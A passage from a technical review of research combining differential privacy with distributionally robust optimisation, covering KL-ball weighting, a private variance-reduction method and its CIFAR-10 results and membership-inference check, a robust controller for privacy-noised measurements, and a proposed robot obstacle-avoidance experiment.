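Most published combinations use KL balls, where robustness and privacy conflict more directly. Robust training raises the influence of the hardest records, but privacy requires a limit on the influence of every record. With a KL penalty of strength λ₀, the worst distribution weights each training record in proportion to e^{loss/λ₀}. At λ₀ = 0.2, a record with a loss of 1 gets 148 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.

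Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty*, reduce the noise that this conflict requires. Their algorithms compute a full gradient only occasionally and otherwise update it by adding the change since the previous step. When the parameters have moved little, a single record has little effect on that change, so little noise is needed to hide the record's effect. For a network with d parameters, they prove that the remaining gradient of the robust objective is of order (√d/(nε))^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best known rate for ordinary private training. A small gradient means that training has nearly stopped improving, but it doesn't certify how the model performs after a shift.

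They tested the algorithms on image datasets, some with classes made artificially rare. In one version of CIFAR-10, half the classes had only 100 training images each. At ε = 0.5, the two new algorithms classified 56.3% and 53.8% of test images correctly, compared with 41.8% and 43.1% for earlier private methods. A non-private robust method reached 67.6%.

Their own privacy test raises doubts about the stated ε. They simulated an attacker who guesses from a model's confidence whether an image was in the training set. With DP at ε = 0.1, an attacker can rank a random training image above a random new one at most about 52.5% of the time, provided that both come from the same distribution and δ is negligible. The simulated attacker did so 97% of the time against one algorithm and 82% against the other, and these rates hardly changed with ε. The attack may have exploited the different mix of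 classes in the training and test images. If it did not, the implementation gives much less privacy than the theory guarantees.

*A Distributionally Robust Optimal Control Approach for Differentially Private Dynamical Systems* (Jang, Teranishi and Kim, 2026) comes closer to robotics. A remote server calculates a machine's controls from its measurements, and the machine adds noise to those measurements to hide its movements from the server. The only information the server has about the noise is that it is Gaussian or Laplace, with a scale in a given range. To handle the uncertainty this privacy noise creates, the server designs a controller for the worst distribution in a KL ball that contains all the possible noise distributions.

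The KL ball makes the problem solvable for linear systems, because the worst case reduces to a standard problem in which the controller minimises the average of an exponential of the cost. It also makes the controller cautious over long runs, because the radius grows in proportion to the number of measurements. For one sensor and 101 measurements, a ball that contains Laplace noise with the same variance as the reference Gaussian needs a radius of about 7.3. That ball also contains distributions in which an event with a probability of 1 in 1,500 under the reference distribution is certain.

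The methods of Xu and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues address both privacy and robustness, but neither uses privacy as the source of robustness. *Differential Privacy via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Selvi, Liu and Wiesemann, 2025) instead applies robust optimisation to the trade-off between privacy and accuracy in published statistics. A search of the work on private DRO and private control found no robot policy trained with both DP and Wasserstein DRO, but the search was too limited to rule one out. The obstacle-avoidance task with 50 controllers would suit a first experiment, because a computer can sample its Gibbs distribution exactly. Researchers could corrupt a few training environments, enlarge the cylinders in the test, and measure how much DP and Wasserstein DRO each contribute.
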